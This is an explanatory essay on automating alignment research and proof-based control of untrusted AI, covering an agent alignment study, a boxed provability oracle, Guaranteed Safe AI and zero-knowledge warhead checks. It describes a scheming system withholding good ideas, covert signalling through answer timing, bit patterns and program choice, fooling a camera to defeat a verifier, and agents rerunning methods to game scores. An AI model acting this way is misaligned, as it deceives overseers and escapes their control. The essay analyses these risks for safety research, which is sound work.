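*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises problems that remain even if the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

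Individually sound studies can also lead to a bad conclusion when combined. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and the overseer sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Papers by copies of the same model may share many such assumptions, including some that nobody has identified.

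Other sciences correct their mistakes over time. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that people may not get the chance to correct a mistake about a powerful AI system, because a wrong safety assessment could lead them to release it before anyone finds the error.

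The two sides partly agree. Carlsmith accepts that any argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement, but is cautiously optimistic that a first automated researcher would need no major conceptual advance beyond experimental work. The sceptical paper argues that even ordinary experiments depend on judgements about what to test and what the results mean, and that people may consistently get these wrong.

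A scheming system might also withhold good ideas. Rerunning its experiments wouldn't reveal this, just as a proof checker can't detect a proof that a system withholds.

### Agents doing alignment research for a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026) tested agents on alignment problems that people already knew how to measure. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden from the agents.

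For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass the tests they were working on.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150. Luck alone could raise such a maximum by several points. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

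A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues included none of the 39 in their reported results. Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and the monitor may have shared blind spots.

The check for side effects was also fairly weak. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. They passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the test rules out a collapse in the models' abilities but doesn't show that those abilities are unchanged.

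In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the result needs to be confirmed with a test that Sonnet 5 did not use when developing the data.

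These experiments support Carlsmith's hope where research has an agreed measure, but they don't answer the sceptical case. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to work that people find hard to judge. People chose the ten faults and built the benchmarks before the agents began. An agent of this kind has no score to improve when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

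## Can a real-world goal be restated as something provable?

An overseer can accept a proof from a system they don't trust, but not most of its claims about the world. They could therefore ask the system only questions that people can state as theorems. More ambitiously, they could describe the world so precisely that "the diamond is safe" becomes a theorem too.

### A system with a one-bit output

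The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the most restrictive design in a dialogue. Alice wants to build a very powerful AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for the answers to do harm. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob worries about what it could do with the radio waves. When she limits its answers to a few bits, Bob replies that it could still send information by varying how long it takes to answer. Even its answer to "which of these two policies is better?" could steer people towards a disaster.

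Alice settles on the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, the system writes a proof from those axioms, and a checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the equipment, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe.

If the checker is sound, the system can't produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only turn a 1 into a 0, by withholding a proof. If people ask about 20 provable theorems in turn, the system can choose among more than a million patterns of ones and zeros, and the pattern may influence what people ask or build next. People could reduce this influence by fixing the list of questions beforehand and releasing each answer at a set time.

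Bob also complains that the oracle is now useless. He works on the theory of building safe AI, where researchers rarely have a precise theorem to prove and spend most of their effort working out what to prove. He guesses that the oracle would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own field by only a week or a month. The system would be more useful if it also suggested theorems, but it would then regain a rich channel for influencing people.

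### From one bit to a full answer

A later proposal extends the oracle to every problem in NP. The system submits a certificate instead of a proof, and the checker again outputs one bit. The bit can confirm that a program meeting a specification exists, but people usually want the program itself.

If the program is released, the system can choose which qualifying program to give. If 1,024 programs meet the specification, picking one conveys ten bits of information, and the system might pick one with a weakness that the specification doesn't rule out. The proposal therefore asks for a unique program, such as the shortest one that qualifies, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. People could extract it one bit at a time by asking whether any qualifying program of that length begins with 0, and so on. There may be no short proof that an answer of "no" is correct, but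 an interactive proof can confirm it, though this may take a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-260 doesn't require these steps, because the number has only one pair of prime factors.

Uniqueness stops the system from choosing a harmful answer. The only correct answer may still be harmful if people wrote the wrong specification.

### Would the oracle be useless?

AI's mathematical results in 2026 partly test Bob's complaint. A single bit confirming the Riemann hypothesis would have been valuable, because thousands of published results had assumed it.

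The faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths fit Bob's view better, because nobody had asked Claude to look for them. Someone could have asked the oracle to prove that 3SUM has an algorithm with an exponent below 2, but an answer of 1 wouldn't have revealed the method.

In both cases people received the full output, which the oracle's design forbids. The results therefore show that untrusted systems can produce valuable proofs, but not that a one-bit version would keep most of the value. Beyond good mathematics, Bob wanted a system that could help protect the world from other dangerous AIs, and neither result does that.

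The NP version could do more, such as designing software that meets a specification, though it could also find weaknesses in other people's software. To use it for a physical device, people would first have to describe the device and its surroundings mathematically.

### A theorem about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs that depend on such descriptions. Each has three parts:

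- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a numerical bound showing how well the system meets the specification in that model.

The world model lets people prove things about outcomes as well as outputs. For example, they can prove that a controller opens a valve whenever a gauge reads above 10 bar by looking at the controller alone, but they also need a model of the tank, the valve and the gauge to prove that the tank won't burst.

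Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The guarantee can be a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan that takes one step a minute for a day (1,440 steps), this lower bound is about 24% if ε is one in 1,000 and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

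Finding a trustworthy value for ε may be very hard. A search for plans that are safe according to the model can favour plans that only look safe because the model is wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may then be much too low, just as a camera that does well on easy jobs may do badly on hard ones.

### Proving that the diamond is safe

Suppose the vault's owner writes a world model with four rules:

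1. The camera shows the diamond only when the diamond is on the pedestal.
2. When the camera stops showing the diamond, every door locks within one second.
3. Nobody can carry the diamond from the pedestal to a door in less than ten seconds.
4. Nothing can pass through a locked door.

The specification is that the diamond never leaves the vault. The proof is short. If a thief lifts the diamond, the camera stops showing it (rule 1) and the doors lock within a second (rule 2). The thief is still inside (rule 3) and can't get out (rule 4). A proof assistant would accept this argument.

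Now suppose the system's plan puts a screen showing a recording of the diamond in front of the camera. The doors stay unlocked and the thief walks out. The proof is still valid, but rule 1 is false.

The owner could change rule 1 to say that the picture is reliable only while nothing is within a metre of the lens. The old proof then fails, and the verifier rejects the plan unless it can also prove that neither the robots nor the thief will come that close. The owner would have to add similar conditions for the cable, the lights, the recording software and fake diamonds. If the model omits one workable way to fool the camera, the verifier can approve a plan that loses the diamond.

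More generally, let M be the set of histories that the model allows under a plan, and let W be the set of histories that could really happen under that plan. The verifier shows that every history in M is safe. This guarantees safety in the real world only if M contains all of W. M may also contain histories that could never happen, and is then called a sound overapproximation. But if the model allows too many histories, the verifier can't prove any plan safe. For example, if the model allows an unknown device to fool any sensor at any time, no plan that relies on sensors will pass.

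Writing the model down still helps, because people can read the four rules and object to them before the plan runs. A reviewer might well ask what happens if an object covers the lens. But the system may know of a trick that no reviewer has thought of. The missing rule is then part of the system's latent knowledge, and the proof doesn't reveal it.

### When AI writes the world model

People are unlikely to write detailed models by hand for every new situation, so they may ask AI to do it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models. In one part of the study, the language models turned written descriptions of nine simple games into formal ones, listing the players, the possible actions and their results. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that the description ran and was consistent,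 but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own version.

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since two people can reasonably divide the same game into different states. But the attempts differed a lot, with a mean structural agreement score of 0.37 out of 1. The most common problem was added structure. Extra possibilities might only make a safety proof more cautious, but the AI-written models also left things out. On average, the five language models reproduced between 31% and 56% of the structure in the researchers' versions. Djaffal and colleagues point out that a correct planner can't make up for a model of the wrong problem.

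*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually had valid syntax but often had the wrong meaning. In one study it describes, of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely. None of the approaches in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful.

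### The argument over guarantees

Andrew Dickson, a critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

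Dickson also doubts that the most important dangers can be modeled, such as whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022 a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by proponents, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine is safe. People could rule out infection without simulating a whole body by checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. They would approve the virus's DNA only if no pair would let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

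The virus example has the same weakness as the vault. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful DNA sequence directly into human cells, which a test of how viruses get in wouldn't cover. Dickson also admits that the essay's wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current technology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is harsher in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the biological proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

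Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. That is a fair reading of the paper, but people would still need to justify the probabilities in the world model.

Proponents would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings while the system runs. If they disagree, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. It makes sense to keep testing the model because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, though one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The monitor can catch ordinary modelling errors, such as a door that locks more slowly than the model predicts. It may miss a doctored camera, because the false picture agrees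 with the model's prediction.

A cautious backup controller also reduces what people have to prove. Before each action, the verifier could check only that the backup could still bring the system to safety a step or two later. This could suit a power grid, where the backup might disconnect part of the network before anything overheats. It would help less in a vault if the system could do something irreversible in one step.

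Dickson also objects that a buyer might have a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine but no easy way to know that the machine on the bench matches the one described in the proof, down to the wiring. The essay suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, though the buyer would then have to trust that hardware.

The two sides disagree less about where the method works. The essay recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. It also says that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. Writing assumptions down doesn't make them true, but it is an advantage when they are short enough to check.

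### What happened to the plan

The largest project to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

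The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. The programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make risky AI openly available.

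Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. Her *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and will apply the tools first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

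Physical systems remain a later goal, and some early projects on them continue. But the programme will first test its tools on software, where people can describe the relevant "world" far more completely than they can describe a vault or a human body. ARIA's stated reasons for this change of direction concern the pace of AI progress and where the programme could help most, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was wrong.

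Proofs are becoming easier to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, built a system in five weeks and verified each layer to a stated standard, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author doesn't claim that other people could do the same. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

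### Where verified software fails

Verified software provides evidence about these assumptions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems for coordinating several computers over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the guarantees.

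The bugs were in the specifications, in the tools around the proof, and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. For example, a proof may assume that the operating system saves a file correctly. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification may require too little. Suppose a bank's customer sends a payment request, gets no reply because of a network fault, and sends it again. If the specification doesn't require the bank to carry out each request at most once, a fully verified program could pay twice.

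Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that the computers follow to stay coordinated, and found none. By contrast, they note, unverified systems are known to have such bugs. In a mailing-list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would look at what other methods achieve with the same resources. That is a good objection to claims about whether verification is worth the resources, but it doesn't change the finding about where the bugs were.

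Verified software can also resist attack. In HACMS, a US military research programme, teams of testers tried to hack into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood the attacks.

This evidence suggests that a proof can remove most errors from the part of a system it covers, leaving the rest where that part meets things outside the proof. In a distributed system, those things are files, messages and a few tools, which people can test or eventually verify too. In the vault, they include everything that could affect the camera.

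### Checking a warhead without learning its design

In nuclear disarmament, people have restated a claim about a physical object as something close to a proof. Under a future treaty, a country (the host) might agree to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors would need to know that each warhead is real, but the host wouldn't let them learn how it works.

Earlier proposals used an information barrier, an electronic device that measures the object, hides the data and shows only whether the object passed. Physics World explains that an inspector might abuse this device to extract the secret data, or the host might abuse it to make a harmless object register as a warhead.

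Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, set out a way to reduce the need for such barriers. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Here the claim is that the object under test matches a reference object that both sides accept as a real warhead. The inspection has four steps:

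1. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the pattern that a real warhead would produce.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the detectors add the neutrons that get through to their preloaded counts.
4. The inspector reads the totals, which should be the same everywhere if both objects are real.

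Suppose the agreed total is 5,000, and a real warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 3,200. At another position, the warhead might let 900 through, so the host preloads 4,100. The inspector sees about 5,000 at both positions and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 2,600 neutrons through at the first position, the total is 5,800. Chance would normally change a count of 5,000 by only about 70, so the inspector can detect the fake.

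A dishonest host could preload one set with 2,400 to compensate for the fake. But if the inspector uses that set on the real warhead and the other on the fake, the totals are 4,200 and 5,800. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. As with the random check of a matrix product, the method works because the inspector chooses after the host has committed to the preloads.

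*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) reports results from computer simulations, including cases where the host had removed material from the test object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the comparison in an experiment. Its detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics to hack. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) presents another method that protects the secret data without electronics or software.

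The mathematics of the random choice is simple, but the conclusion still depends on physical assumptions:

| What the inspector assumes | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The reference object is a real warhead | Two identical fakes would match |
| Nobody swaps an object before, during or after the test | The host could test a real warhead and dismantle a fake |
| Nobody can alter the detectors after the inspector assigns them | The host could change the preloaded counts to suit the choice |
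| The detectors and the neutron beam work the same way for both objects | A weaker beam could hide a difference |
| The host can't predict or influence the choice | The host could prepare the right set for the fake every time |
| A fake can't produce the same neutron pattern as a real warhead | A well-designed fake could pass every round |

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call this kind of comparison template matching. It shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors need other evidence that the template is genuine. They might choose it at random from missiles on active duty, where a fake would weaken the host's defences, and then keep it under seals and constant watch. Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the host had hidden other warheads.

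The vault's owner could use a similar test to check whether the stone on the pedestal is the original, if they had recorded a trusted template beforehand. But inspectors can take joint control of a room and its equipment for the few hours a test takes, while the owner needs the diamond to stay safe all day in a room that the system runs.
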